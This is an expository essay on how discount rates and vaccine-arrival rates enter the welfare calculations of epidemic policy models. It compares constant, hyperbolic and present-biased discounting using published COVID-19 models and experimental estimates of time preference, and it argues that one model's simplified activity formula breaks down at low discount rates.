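# Discounting future utility in epidemic policy models: which rate to use, and what is known about individual time preference

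## How discounting enters the welfare calculation of an epidemic policy

Discounting means giving an outcome less weight the later it comes. Governments discount when they compare the price of a bridge with the journeys it will shorten over the next fifty years, and during the COVID-19 pandemic economists applied the same practice to models of lockdowns, distancing and vaccination. A lockdown immediately takes away income, company and schooling. The infections it prevents would have come weeks later and the deaths later still, and some of the harm on either side, such as chronic illness or a lost year of school, lasts for decades. Judging whether the lockdown is worthwhile requires putting all these effects on one scale. The discount rate, which is the proportional fall in an outcome's weight per day or year of delay, determines how much the later effects count.

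Economists and philosophers disagree about how high the discount rate should be. Some take it from experiments in which people choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. These experiments often yield high rates, though even a high rate can look tiny when stated per day. Some use an ordinary economic rate of around 5% a year and add the chance that a vaccine ends the epidemic. Others hold that a day of illness matters equally whenever it falls, and still others would use different rates for predicting behaviour and judging policy.

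### The epidemic and the planner's sum

Most epidemic models in economics build on the SIR model, which William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927. It sorts a population into the susceptible (S), who can still catch the disease, the infected (I), who can pass it on, and the recovered (R), who are immune. The three shares change over time according to

dS/dt = −bSI,  dI/dt = bSI − γI,  dR/dt = γI

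where dS/dt is the speed at which S changes, b is the transmission rate, and γ is the share of infected people who stop being infectious each day. New infections depend on S times I because the disease spreads only when a susceptible person meets an infected one. For COVID-19, Alvarez, Argente and Lippi (2020), in *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lockdown*, set b at 0.2 a day and γ at 1/18, which means an illness of 18 days on average. If 98% of people are susceptible and 1% infected, just under 0.2% of the population catches the disease that day and less than 0.06% gets over it, so the number of infected people grows by about 14% a day. It starts to shrink only when the susceptible share falls below γ/b, here 28%.

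Distancing lowers b steeply because a meeting requires both people to be out of the house. If everyone halves their social activity, meetings between susceptible and infected people fall to a quarter.

The economist then imagines a decision maker, the planner, who chooses how much activity to allow on each day so as to maximise total welfare:

W = sum over days t = 0, 1, 2, … of exp(−ρt) × [B(t) − C(t)]

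W is total welfare and t counts days from the start. B(t) is the benefit people get on day t from activities such as work, shopping and seeing friends. C(t) is the welfare lost to illness and death on day t. ρ (rho) is the discount rate per day, and exp(−ρt) is the weight of day t. The weight equals 1 on day 0 and shrinks steadily afterwards, unless ρ is zero, in which case every day counts the same.

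The discount rate ρ can determine whether a restriction is justified. Suppose a restriction lowers welfare by 100 units today and prevents illness that would lower it by 120 units sixty days from now. If ρ is 5% a year, preventing that illness is worth 119 units today, so the planner imposes the restriction. If ρ is 1% a day, it is worth 66 units, so the planner does not.

Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer (2020), in *Internal and External Effects of Social Distancing in a Pandemic*, fill in the brackets with utility, the economist's measure of wellbeing. Their planner sums (S + I)u(A) − γIκ over time, weighting each moment by exp(−(ρ + δ)t), where ρ is the discount rate and δ is the rate at which a cure arrives. The utility of activity level A, u(A), is set to zero at normal activity, so any distancing counts as a loss. The expected cost of an infection, κ, is the chance of dying from it times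 the value of a statistical life, which is the value per death avoided implied by what people will pay for small cuts in their risk of dying. The two rates can be added because a constant chance of vaccination works exactly like exponential discounting, as Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2023) show in *Rational social distancing in epidemics with uncertain vaccination timing*.

Other models count output. In the version by Calvia, Gozzi and colleagues (2022), in *A simple planning problem for COVID-19 lockdown*, which analyses the model of Alvarez and colleagues, the planner's flow of value is

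(1 − D − (S + I)L) × w − χ × (deaths at that moment)

with D the share of the population that has died, L the share of susceptible and infected people in lockdown, w the output of one person at work and χ an extra charge for each death. Everyone alive and outside lockdown produces; everyone else produces nothing.

### Utility, money and years of life

The two versions discount different things, so the same percentage means something different in each. Frank Ramsey drew the distinction in 1928, in a passage quoted by Ericson and Laibson (2018) in *Intertemporal Choice*. He argued that anyone who can borrow and lend at interest must discount money at the interest rate, but that "my rate of discount for utility may be quite different". Ericson and Laibson give the example of a salary that reaches the bank on Monday instead of Friday. If the interest rate is zero and the employee has enough savings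 to cover the weekend, the employee loses nothing, because the delay changes when the money arrives but not when the employee's pleasures and pains occur.

Pure time preference is the name for giving wellbeing less weight only because it comes later. The consumption discount rate is the rate that applies to money or goods. It is usually higher, because people may be richer later and an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. The Ramsey rule connects the two:

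consumption discount rate = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per head, and η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility, the percentage by which the value of an extra pound falls when consumption rises by 1%. If ρ is 1% a year, η is 1.5 and g is 2% a year, the consumption discount rate is 1% + 1.5 × 2% = 4%, and £100 due in ten years is worth £67 today. If ρ were zero, the rate would still be 3%, so a planner can discount money without discounting wellbeing. Applying an interest rate of 4% or 5% to utility is a mistake, because it treats income growth as a reason to care less about later suffering.

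The rule assumes steady growth, which an epidemic interrupts. If a lockdown cuts someone's consumption by 10%, then with η = 1.5 an extra pound during those months does about 17% more good than it did before. Discounting at 4% a year lowers the weight on that pound by only about 1% over a few months, so the drop in consumption matters far more.

Years of life are the third thing a model can discount. Health economists often measure these in QALYs (quality-adjusted life years), where one QALY is a year in full health. The model then discounts a death once for happening later than today, and again for each further year the person would have lived, since those years lie later still. The present value of T more years of life at rate r is (1 − exp(−rT))/r, so ten lost years at 5% count as 7.9 years.

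This second discount can be built into the money value a model puts on a death. Alvarez and colleagues use w/r + χ, the discounted value of the victim's future output plus the extra charge. With r at 5% and χ at zero, that is 20 times yearly GDP per head, or about $1.3 million. They chose it partly because it is close to an estimate by the economists Hall, Jones and Klenow, based on ten years lost per victim, each worth three times yearly consumption, with consumption at two thirds of GDP. If χ stays at zero, the two figures agree only when r is 5%. The formula gives 40 years of GDP per head at 2.5% and 10 years at 10%. Varying r to test the planner's impatience therefore also changes the value of a life, unless χ is reset each time. In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, the value of a statistical life is a fixed charge at the moment of death, so changing ρ alters only the weight given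 to when people die.

### Constant rates and falling rates

A discount function D(t) gives the weight of an outcome at delay t. The discount rate at that delay, −D′(t)/D(t), is the proportional rate at which the weight falls. The three functions that matter for epidemic policy differ in how this rate depends on the delay.

Exponential discounting keeps it constant:

D(t) = exp(−ρt), or delta to the power t, with delta = exp(−ρ)

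The discount factor delta is the weight of the next period relative to this one, and its size depends on the length of the period. In *Optimal Epidemic Control in Equilibrium with Imperfect Testing and Enforcement* (Phelan and Toda, 2021), a period lasts Δ and the discount factor is exp(−rΔ). With r at 5% a year, the discount factor is 0.99986 for a day, 0.99904 for a week and 0.951 for a year, all for the same degree of patience. Papers use these terms loosely, and several call r itself a discount factor, so a reader has to check whether a figure such as 0.95 is for a day or a year.

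Hyperbolic discounting has a rate that is high for short delays and falls as the delay grows. The usual form is

D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

and its discount rate is k/(1 + kt). With k = 0.01 a day the rate starts at 1% a day. After a year it is about 0.2% a day, and after ten years it is under 0.03% a day, or a little less than 10% a year. No single number describes such a person. The rate that an experimenter finds depends on how long the rewards in the experiment were delayed.

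The beta-delta model, or present bias, replaces the smooth fall with a single step:

D(0) = 1, and D(t) = beta × delta to the power t for every later period

The model multiplies all utility after the present by the same extra factor, beta, and otherwise discounts it by a constant factor, delta, per period. With beta = 0.7 and a yearly rate of 5%, the weight drops by 30% between today and tomorrow and then by 0.014% a day. If beta is 1, the model reduces to exponential discounting. Ericson and Laibson note that estimates typically put beta well below 1 and delta close to 1. Phelps and Pollak first used the formula in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about later ones, and it was later applied to a single person's choices.

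Besides changing the weights, a falling discount rate produces time inconsistency, meaning that a person prefers one plan in advance and another when the moment comes, even without new information. Ericson and Laibson give the example of someone who always plans to exercise tomorrow. In an epidemic, suppose that skipping a party means losing 8 units of fun that night and gaining 10 units of better health later. With beta = 0.7, and delta close enough to 1 to ignore, a person thinking about next week's party multiplies both by 0.7, compares 5.6 with 7 and decides to stay at home. On the night, the fun is immediate and counts in full, so the person compares 8 with 7 and goes. Under exponential discounting, the person would make the same choice on both dates. Reddinger's *Temptation* (2024) describes exponential choosers as dynamically consistent, provided their tastes stay the same, and choosers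 with beta below 1 as continually revising their plans in favour of the present.

### Small daily rates and large yearly ones

Epidemic models often run in days, and daily discount rates are easy to misread. An annual rate of 5% is 0.0137% a day, so a rate of 0.1% a day is about seven times as high, though it looks lower.

| Discount rate | Weight after 30 days | Weight after one year | Weight after ten years | Ten more years of life, seen from their start |
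|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year (0.0137% a day) | 0.996 | 0.951 | 0.607 | 7.9 years |
| 0.1% a day | 0.970 | 0.694 | 0.026 | 2.7 years |
| 1% a day | 0.741 | 0.026 | practically zero | 100 days |
| Hyperbolic, starting at 1% a day | 0.769 | 0.215 | 0.027 | 1 year |

The rows differ little over the first month but greatly over longer periods, so a modeller who looks only at the peak of an outbreak could miss the effect of the discount rate. At 1% a day, a harm a year from now counts for less than a thirtieth of the same harm today, and a harm ten years from now has a weight of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶. At that weight, an injury to all eight billion people alive would matter about a millionth as much as the same injury to one person now.

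The last two rows start from the same daily rate. Suppose an experiment offers rewards a few weeks apart and finds that people discount at about 1% a day. An exponential model with that rate implicitly assumes that people almost wholly ignore next year. A hyperbolic curve fits the same few weeks nearly as well but gives next year eight times the weight. At ten years, the curve gives almost the same weight as a constant rate of 0.1% a day, a tenth of the measured rate. The hyperbolic curve is also an extrapolation, since an experiment over a few weeks cannot show how people weigh a harm ten years away. Researchers also dispute whether such choices measure the discounting of utility at all.

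The last column matters for valuing deaths. At a discount rate of 1% a day, ten years of life count as 100 days, and so does an endless life, because the years beyond the first add almost nothing. With that rate and χ set to zero in the formula of Alvarez and colleagues, the planner's loss from a death is 100 days of one person's output.

### The individual's rate and the planner's

A planner uses the sum to rank policies, but individuals also weigh the present against the future when they choose how to act. *Game Theory of Social Distancing in Response to an Epidemic* (Reluga, 2010) presents an early model that accommodates both calculations. Each susceptible person chooses how much money, convenience or company to give up each day to distance. Giving up an amount c reduces the person's risk of infection to σ(c) = 1/(1 + mc) of its normal level, where m measures how efficient distancing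 is. Because one person among millions cannot change the course of the epidemic, each takes the number of infected people as given and chooses the best response. Distancing is in equilibrium when everyone's choice is the best response to everyone else's.

Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Epidemic Spreading and Human Decision-making*, write the model out in full. The unit of time is one disease generation, the average length of an infection, and the unit of cost is one generation of illness. For the community, the total cost up to a vaccination date T is

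the integral from 0 to T of (c̄S + I) exp(−ht) dt, plus I(T) exp(−hT)/(1 + h)

where c̄ is average spending on distancing and h is the discount rate per generation. The last term covers people who are still ill when the vaccine comes. Their illness runs on for one generation on average, and discounting over that stretch turns a cost of 1 into 1/(1 + h).

The individual's calculation contains h as well. Let X be the expected future cost to someone still susceptible and Y the cost to someone newly infected, which is again 1/(1 + h). Then, with the equations rearranged as costs,

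−dX/dt = c + σ(c)I(Y − X) − hX

The right-hand side adds today's spending to today's chance of infection times the extra cost of infection, then subtracts hX to discount future costs. A person's gain from distancing is proportional to Y − X, the difference in cost between being ill now and staying susceptible.

Reluga then set h to zero in all his calculations, reasoning that epidemics run much faster than the demographic processes that govern the discount rate, so his results are undiscounted. Without a vaccine, equilibrium distancing starts only partway into the epidemic and never saves more than 30% of the cost of infection. In one example, people save half of that cost if a vaccine arrives after 8.6 generations and 80% if it arrives after 6.5. With the 18-day illness of the COVID-19 models, 8.6 generations are 155 days. Discounting at 5% a year gives the last of those days a weight of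 0.98, so leaving it out changes little, but discounting at 1% a day gives that day a weight of 0.21, which would matter much more.

Discounting can make distancing more or less worthwhile, depending on when the harm from infection occurs. Reluga expected it to make distancing less worthwhile, because it shrinks long-term risks relative to the immediate cost of staying away from others. This holds for harm that comes long after infection, but in his equations illness follows infection at once, so discounting also rewards delaying infection. Suppose someone avoids infection today but still has a 60% chance of catching the disease 90 days later, and has no later distancing costs. Without discounting, avoiding infection today is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 of the cost of an infection. At a discount rate of 1% a day, the cost of infection today falls to 0.85 and the expected cost of later infection falls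 to 0.21, so avoiding infection today is worth 0.64 and the person has more reason to distance. If most of the harm were chronic illness a decade later, the same rate would remove nearly all of the reason to distance.

Game theorists have mostly followed Reluga in dropping the discount term. In *Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics*, where infection is permanent, Olson and Reluga (2026) write each person's expected cost as a sum over time of exp(−ht) × (spending + chance of infection × cost of infection) × (chance of still being susceptible), then set the discount rate h to zero. Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2025) include no discount term in *Self-organized social distancing during epidemics*.

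In Reluga's model the same h applies to the community's cost and the individual's, and Farboodi and colleagues likewise weight both objectives by exp(−(ρ + δ)t). They still find that the expected cost of COVID-19 in the United States is $12,700 per person when people act in their own interest and $8,100 under the best policy. The gap arises because people do not take into account the harm of infecting others, not because they are more impatient than the planner.

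The mathematics does not require the individual's discount rate to equal the planner's. The individual's rate affects behaviour and therefore the epidemic itself, so a higher rate can increase or reduce infections. The planner's rate changes how each possible course of events is scored, and affects behaviour only if the planner acts on it. *Epidemic dynamics with homophily, vaccination choices, and pseudoscience attitudes* (2020) gives an example in which only the planner's rate changes. The disease spreads at different speeds in two groups, people who vaccinate and people who distrust vaccines. A patient planner finds a heavier burden of infection among the distrustful. A higher planner's discount rate can reverse this ranking because it gives more relative weight to the group that falls ill earlier, although the same people catch the disease on the same days.

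## The case for using the rate people show in their own choices

Under a lockdown, people give up income and company now, largely to protect their own health later. One view holds that a planner should discount the future at the rate those people use, and should find that rate by observing their choices. Suppose everyone in a country discounts wellbeing at 1% a day. They would all reject the restriction in the earlier example, whose benefit comes sixty days after its cost, but a planner who discounts at 5% a year would impose it on them. The planner could not justify this by saying that the restriction protects other people, because each person already counted the protection they get from everyone else's restraint when rejecting it.

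Economists already defer to people's choices about risk when they calculate the value of a statistical life. A planner who accepts the public's attitude to risk but overrules its attitude to delay needs a reason for the difference. Using people's own discount rate also suits epidemics better than climate policy, where one generation bears the burden and another benefits. A wave of infection lasts months, so most people who live under the restrictions are also around to benefit. The case is weakest for children, who had no say in the policy and may feel the effects of lost schooling for decades.

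Some models assume part of this view without arguing for it. *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic* defines social welfare as the sum of everyone's utility at each moment, discounted at a single rate ρ, so the public and the planner have the same rate. Chakrabarti, Krasikov and Lamba (2022), in *Behavioral epidemiology*, make individuals as forward-looking as the government in their baseline. Neither assumption determines how high the rate should be. A modeller who wants to defer to the public could take the number from experiments or from the interest rates at which people save.

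Nowak, Nascimento de Lima and Vardavas, in *The cost of myopic pandemic response*, do cite research on present bias, and they take it to its extreme. At each moment their planner compares the cost of distancing in the next instant with the cost of the infections that occur in that instant, and ignores the further infections those will cause. The planner then sets the reproduction number, the average number of people one case would infect if everyone were susceptible, at

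R = cR₀/(c + R₀SI)

where R₀ is the reproduction number at normal activity and c is the cost of distancing relative to the cost of infection. With c at 0.1, R₀ at 3, 1% of people infected and nearly everyone else susceptible, the planner cuts R from 3 to about 2.3. Over the whole epidemic, this policy always costs more than the best plan made in advance. In some runs its total cost comes close to 1.25, where 1 is the cost of infecting the entire population, while the cost of the best plan never exceeds 1. Nowak and colleagues therefore treat short-sightedness as a mistake and measure its price. Someone who thinks that the public's impatience should count would object to their scoring, which adds up costs without discounting them.

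### Turning a falling curve into one daily rate

A modeller can get a constant daily rate from research on hyperbolic discounting by taking a choice between a sooner and a later reward, finding the yearly rate that makes the two equal in value, and dividing by 365. But the result depends on the delay in the experiment.

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people to imagine that they had won some money and to state how much they would need later to make waiting as attractive as having it at once. The typical respondent was indifferent between $15 now and $30 in three months, $60 in a year or $100 in three years. The implied rate is

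rate = ln(later sum / sooner sum) / delay

which gives ln(2)/0.25, or 277% a year, for the three-month delay, 139% for the one-year delay and 63% for the three-year delay. These are continuously compounded rates, so 277% a year means that the required sum doubles every three months and grows sixteenfold in a year. Per day, the three rates are 0.76%, 0.38% and 0.17%.

Each of them reproduces the answer it came from and misses the other two:

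| Constant rate | Sum needed after three months | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Thaler's respondents wanted | $30 | $60 | $100 |
| 0.76% a day | $30 | $240 | $61,440 |
| 0.38% a day | $21 | $60 | $960 |
| 0.17% a day | $18 | $28 | $100 |

A modeller who used a rate of 0.76% a day would conclude that people want over $61,000 in three years in place of $15 today, about 600 times what they asked for. Using 0.17% a day would greatly overstate their patience over the next few months, when most of the costs and benefits of a lockdown occur.

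All three figures are also averages over the whole delay, so they don't show how fast the rate falls within it. Between the third month and the end of the first year, the required sum rises from $30 to $60, a rate of 92% a year or 0.25% a day. Between the first year and the third, it rises from $60 to $100, a rate of 26% a year or 0.07% a day. Even the standard hyperbolic curve, 1/(1 + kt), cannot match all the answers with one value of k. The value would have to be 4 a year for the three-month answer, 3 for the one-year answer and 1.9 for the three-year answer.

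The modeller could instead choose the constant rate that gives all the days up to some cut-off the same total weight as the curve does. For a hyperbolic curve with k = 0.01 a day, that rate is 0.85% a day over sixty days, 0.50% over eighteen months and 0.28% over ten years. This method uses the whole curve up to the cut-off, but the result still depends on which cut-off the modeller chooses. No single cut-off suits a planner who counts both next month's infections and the chronic illness of the next decade.

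A constant rate has the practical advantage of preventing time inconsistency, but it ignores the main research finding that people's discount rates fall as the delay grows.

Differences between people raise the same problem for the planner. Suppose half the population discounts at a constant 10% a year and the other half at a constant 100%. The average weight they give to an outcome is 0.64 after one year, 0.31 after five years and 0.18 after ten, which correspond to average rates of 45%, 24% and 17% a year. The impatient half gives almost no weight to distant outcomes, so the average depends increasingly on the patient half. A planner who averages people's weights therefore gets a falling rate, even if nobody discounts hyperbolically.

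### The middle of the published estimates

Pooling many experiments avoids having to pick one. Michaillat and Saez (2019) did this for a model of recessions and interest rates in *Resolving New Keynesian Anomalies with Wealth in the Utility Function*. They took the mean estimate from each of the 43 studies in a survey by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, and the median of those means was 35% a year. Because the surveyed studies assume a constant rate, Michaillat and Saez repeated the calculation with 16 more recent studies that offered real rewards and allowed for present bias, and found a median of 43%.

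Divided by 365, these medians are 0.096% and 0.118% a day. A modeller who wants a constant daily rate of about 0.1% can therefore find support more easily in the experimental literature as a whole than in any one experiment. Rates this high have a large effect on a welfare calculation. A death eighteen months from now gets a weight of 0.59 at 35% a year and 0.52 at 43%, compared with 0.93 at 5%, before any further discounting of the years of life lost.

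The estimates vary widely around these medians. The mean estimate is above 27% a year in 13 of the 16 recent studies. The experiments also used different delays, so a median of their results mixes short-run and long-run rates.

Michaillat and Saez argue that 43% is, if anything, too low. All 16 studies paid people in money, and experiments that offer goods or experiences find higher rates. But they acknowledge that the choices of people who can borrow and save freely might reveal only the interest rate available to them, in which case the monetary experiments would not measure how people discount consumption.

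Saving behaviour seems to imply a much lower discount rate than the experiments do. Macroeconomists typically set the rate below 5% a year, to match the interest rates at which people are willing to save. In the standard model, a household whose spending stays level must discount at the interest rate, and one that discounted at 43% while earning 2% would spend its savings. Michaillat and Saez reconcile high discount rates with low interest rates by assuming that people also enjoy owning wealth, because it brings social status. With interest at 2%, that enjoyment has to be worth another 41% a year to someone who discounts at 43%.

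If people save partly for reasons other than patience, they are more impatient than interest rates suggest, and a planner who defers to the public has reason to prefer the experimental rate. If they save simply because they are patient, the planner should use a rate near 5%. Following people's choices therefore does not settle which rate to use, because the same people appear more impatient in experiments than in their saving.

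### A discount factor of 0.9 a day

Some models of individual behaviour use much higher rates than the surveyed experiments support. Nemati Fard, Starnini and Tizzoni (2023), in *Modeling adaptive forward-looking behavior in epidemics on networks*, set the discount factor at 0.9 a day. This is a rate of 10.5% a day, about a hundred times the medians of Michaillat and Saez. At this rate, utility a week away counts for 48% of today's, and a month away for 4%. They tried factors from 0.8 to 0.95 and saw no qualitative change in their results.

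Nemati Fard and colleagues argue that people are unlikely to plan far ahead, and that the discount factor should also cover the hope of a cure or vaccine. They do not appeal to hyperbolic discounting. The hope of a cure or vaccine can explain little of their rate of 10.5% a day. If ordinary impatience is 0.1% a day, the remaining 10.4% would mean that people expect a cure in about ten days. Phelan and Toda, who model the vaccine separately, put the chance of its arrival at 1 in 365 a day. Schnyder and colleagues also model the vaccine's timing separately, and they leave out economic discounting altogether. The high rate therefore has to rest mostly on people's short planning horizons.

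In Nemati Fard and colleagues' model, each person chooses a level of social activity, a, between 0 and 1. The daily utility of activity is log(a) − a + 1, which is zero at normal activity (a = 1) and negative below it. Each day of illness reduces utility by U. Infected people recover with probability μ per day. By assumption, people behave the same way whether or not they are infected, and everyone expects today's infection level and behaviour to continue forever.

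Under those assumptions, the utility of activity is the same every day, and its discounted sum is (log(a) − a + 1)/(1 − delta), where delta is the discount factor. An infection costs

α = U/(1 − delta × (1 − μ))

because each further day of illness counts for less and is less likely to happen. If the risk of infection is P a day, the person might catch the disease tomorrow, the day after or at any later date. Adding up these possibilities, each discounted to today, gives an expected loss of

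α × delta × P/(1 − delta + delta × P)

Nemati Fard and colleagues then treat P as small and drop it from the denominator. The person's total expected utility becomes

(log(a) − a + 1 − α × delta × P)/(1 − delta)

P is proportional to the person's own activity, so write it as p × a, where p is the daily risk at normal activity. Maximising over a gives the optimal activity:

a = 1/(1 + α × delta × p)

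In the calibrated model, the disease has an R₀ of 3 and the illness lasts ten days. If 1% of people are infected and everyone else behaves normally, the daily infection risk, p, is 0.3%. With α at 100, the person cuts activity to 79% of normal. The top line of the expected utility contains only one day's activity and one day's risk, so people in effect decide one day at a time. Their response has the same mathematical form as the rule that Nowak and colleagues' myopic planner follows.

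Nemati Fard and colleagues point out that without discounting, people in their model would not react to the disease at all. When delta is 1, the expected loss equals α whatever the value of P. Someone who expects the same risk every day forever expects to catch the disease eventually, so caution can only postpone the illness. A person who does not discount gains nothing from postponing it and so has no reason to see fewer people.

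Yet their formula for optimal activity gives the opposite result. Setting delta to 1 gives a = 1/(1 + αp), which is more cautious than the result at any lower factor. The mistake comes from dropping P from the denominator. Nemati Fard and colleagues require P to be much smaller than 1, but the simplification works only if P is much smaller than 1 − delta. At a discount factor of 0.9, a risk of 0.3% is small compared with 10%, so the formula works. At a discount rate of 5% a year, 1 − delta is 0.0137%, and the risk is about 22 times larger.

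Keeping P in the denominator gives a corrected condition:

a = 1/(1 + α × delta × p × [(1 − delta)/(1 − delta + delta × p × a)]²)

The table compares the two formulas with 1% of people infected. The daily loss from illness, U, stays at 19, which makes α equal to 100 at a factor of 0.9.

| Discount factor per day | Discount rate | Cost of an infection, α | Activity by the simplified formula | Activity by the corrected formula |
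|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 22% a day | 68 | 86% | 86% |
| 0.9 | 10.5% a day | 100 | 79% | 79% |
| 0.95 | 5.1% a day | 131 | 73% | 74% |
| 0.98 | 2% a day | 161 | 68% | 72% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% a day | 188 | 64% | 96% |
| 0.99986 | 5% a year | 190 | 64% | 99.9% |

At the 0.1% a day suggested by the surveyed experiments, people in this model would hardly change their behaviour, and at 5% a year they would ignore the epidemic. The model needs a very high discount rate to produce the caution people show in epidemics because it is built on the assumption that today's risk will last forever. In Reluga's model, described earlier, people foresee the end of the epidemic and distance themselves without any discounting, because someone who stays uninfected until the end may avoid the disease altogether. A factor of 0.9 is therefore poor evidence about how impatient people are.

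The table also shows that α rises with the discount factor. Someone who cares more about the future gives more weight to the later days of an illness, so the cost of an infection is 3.6 times U at a factor of 0.8 and 10 times U without discounting. The paper's text wrongly states that the cost falls as the discount factor rises, but the formula is correct. In *Social distancing in macroeconomic models*, where an infected person loses the next period's wages, individuals also distance more when their discount factor is higher.

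This relationship helps explain why Nemati Fard and colleagues found the factor made so little difference. They choose α separately from the factor. With α fixed at 100, moving the factor from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers activity only from 81% to 78%. If the daily cost of illness is fixed instead, the same change lowers activity from 86% to 73%.

### Planning horizons

A modeller can give people a planning horizon instead of a discount rate, so that they count every day up to a set date in full and ignore everything after it. In *Planning horizon affects prophylactic decision-making and epidemic dynamics* (Nardin et al., 2016), each person chooses either normal behaviour or precautions such as wearing a mask, whichever gives the higher total payoff up to the horizon. Like Nemati Fard and colleagues, Nardin et al. model people as assuming that the current level of infection will last.

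They found that people take precautions only when the horizon is of intermediate length. One of their two hypothetical diseases is mild, lasts 8 time units on average and does no lasting harm. A healthy person gets a payoff of 1 per unit of time, or 0.95 while taking precautions, and a sick person gets 0.6. Precautions cut the chance of infection by 99%. If 15% of the population is infected, the expected losses are roughly as follows:

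| Planning horizon | Expected loss without precautions | Expected loss with precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 time units | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 20 time units | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| 100 time units | 3.1 | 5.0 |

Over a horizon of 5 time units, infection is unlikely and most of any illness would fall beyond the horizon, so precautions are not worthwhile. Over 20 time units, the risk is high enough to justify them. Over 100, an unprotected person will almost certainly catch the disease, but the illness reduces utility by only about 3 in total. Precautions would reduce it by 5 because they have to continue throughout, so the person does better to get the illness over with.

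The corrected formula for Nemati Fard's model gives the same pattern. People are most cautious at a discount factor of about 0.98, and less cautious if they are either more or less patient than that. In both models, patient people stop protecting themselves because they believe the danger will never pass.

More infection does not always lead to more caution. For some planning horizons and levels of protection, Nardin et al. found that people take precautions only while infection is between two thresholds. Above the upper threshold, they expect to be infected whatever they do. Precautions lower an epidemic's peak and make the epidemic last longer, and they can cause further waves as people abandon and resume them.

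Nemati Fard and colleagues considered a planning horizon but rejected it, partly because the value of the future suddenly drops to zero at the cut-off and partly because it adds another parameter. The horizon in Nardin et al. replaces the discount factor, so the second objection applies only to models that use both. *Heterogeneous adaptive behavioral responses may increase epidemic burden* combines a planning horizon with ordinary discounting at 5% a year, so people in that model can be short-sighted without being especially impatient.

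This difference matters for the view that policy should follow the public's own trade-offs. *Time-varying Cost of Distancing* (2022) defends short-sighted behaviour on the ground that the course of an epidemic is hard to predict, and Nemati Fard and colleagues also argue that people may not know how fast a disease spreads or how long it lasts. Someone who plans only two weeks ahead because of this uncertainty may care as much about being ill in three months as about being ill tomorrow. If so, a planner who discounted at 10% a day to match this person's behaviour would reproduce the effects of missing information and neglect harms that the person wants to avoid.

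## The case for an ordinary economic rate plus the chance of a vaccine

A very high discount rate can stand in for missing information or the hope of a cure, but modellers can also represent these directly. Many economists who studied COVID-19 policy did this for the vaccine. They discounted at the 3% to 5% a year that economists commonly use for other decisions and added a vaccine arrival rate, the chance per day that a vaccine ends the epidemic. The two numbers depend on different evidence, because the discount rate expresses how much later outcomes should count, while the arrival rate is a forecast that news from vaccine trials can improve.

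### The opportunity cost of money

The main defence of an ordinary economic rate is opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of a resource. Suppose a government can spend £100 million today on a measure that prevents illness a year from now, and the people it protects would value that protection at £103 million then. If investments earn 5% a year, the government could instead invest the £100 million, pay those people £103 million a year later and have £2 million left. Provided the payment makes up for the illness, nobody is worse off than under the measure and someone is better off. The measure is therefore a good use of the money only if its benefit next year is worth at least £105 million. Applying this test to every project amounts to discounting at 5% a year.

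The discount in this argument reflects only what the money could earn in the meantime, so someone can accept the argument without thinking that next year's patients matter less than this year's.

The same reasoning extends to benefits measured in health. Suppose that £20,000 buys one year of healthy life, this year or next, and that a planner discounts money at 5% a year and health not at all. Spending £1 million today buys 50 healthy years, whereas investing it and spending £1.05 million next year buys 52.5. The planner prefers to wait, makes the same choice each year, and never spends the money. Discounting health at 5% too removes the reason to wait. If the price of a healthy year rises by 2% a year, the £1.05 million buys only 51.5 years next year, and discounting health at about 3% is enough to remove the reason to wait.

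This puzzle matters less in an epidemic, because the planner cannot postpone a lockdown and still get the same benefit. Without a lockdown this month, the infections it would have prevented will happen this month or soon after, and a richer government next year cannot undo them. It can only buy other kinds of health care with the money.

### What a market return measures

The main weakness of the argument is that a market return applies to money and partly reflects economic growth, not only the weight people give to later wellbeing. With the values used earlier for the Ramsey rule, 2% growth and an elasticity of 1.5, growth accounts for three percentage points of a 5% return, leaving 2% for pure time preference.

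Another part pays investors for bearing risk. If shares return 5% a year on average and safe government bonds return 2%, the extra three points compensate shareholders for the danger of a crash. Putting the safe 2% into the Ramsey rule gives a rate of pure time preference of −1%, so later wellbeing would count for slightly more than present wellbeing. A planner can get anything from −1% to 5% out of the same markets, depending on the asset and the adjustments.

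Epidemic restrictions also carry a different risk from shares. They prevent the most harm when the disease turns out worse than expected, which is when incomes are likely to fall furthest. This makes them similar to insurance, on which people accept a low or even negative average return. A planner who bases the discount rate on investments with similar risk would therefore choose a rate below the average return on shares.

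Much of what people lose in a lockdown could not have been invested to earn a return. A government that keeps restaurants open may save money on support payments and invest it, but a family that keeps its Sunday lunches has no extra money to invest. Compensation is also impossible for people who die. The planner can still compare total gains with total losses, but adding up different people's gains and losses is a moral judgement, which cannot be derived from the market return.

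Opportunity cost is therefore a better reason to discount in models that count money than in models that count utility. Alvarez and colleagues add up output and a money charge for each death, and they set the planner's rate to match a 5% annual interest rate. Phelan and Toda also use 5% a year, but their planner adds up the utility of activity, so an interest rate does not justify the figure. Discounting at 5% makes little difference within an epidemic, since it gives utility eighteen months away a weight of 0.93 instead of 1. The effect grows with the delay, which is why Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus could disagree so sharply about the rate for climate policy.

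### How the chance of a vaccine becomes a discount rate

Suppose a vaccine has the same chance, ν (nu) a day, of arriving on every day until it comes, and that it ends the epidemic at once. The chance that no vaccine arrives in a short interval of length Δ is 1 − νΔ. A stretch of t days contains t/Δ such intervals, so the chance of reaching day t without a vaccine is

(1 − νΔ) to the power t/Δ

which approaches exp(−νt) as the intervals get shorter. For ν = 1/365.25 and t = 30 days, both expressions give 0.921.

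Let u(t) be welfare on day t if the epidemic is still going on. The planner receives it only if no vaccine has come, and discounts it at r, so its expected contribution is

exp(−rt) × exp(−νt) × u(t) = exp(−(r + ν)t) × u(t)

The vaccine rate and the discount rate add up because multiplying two exponentials adds their exponents.

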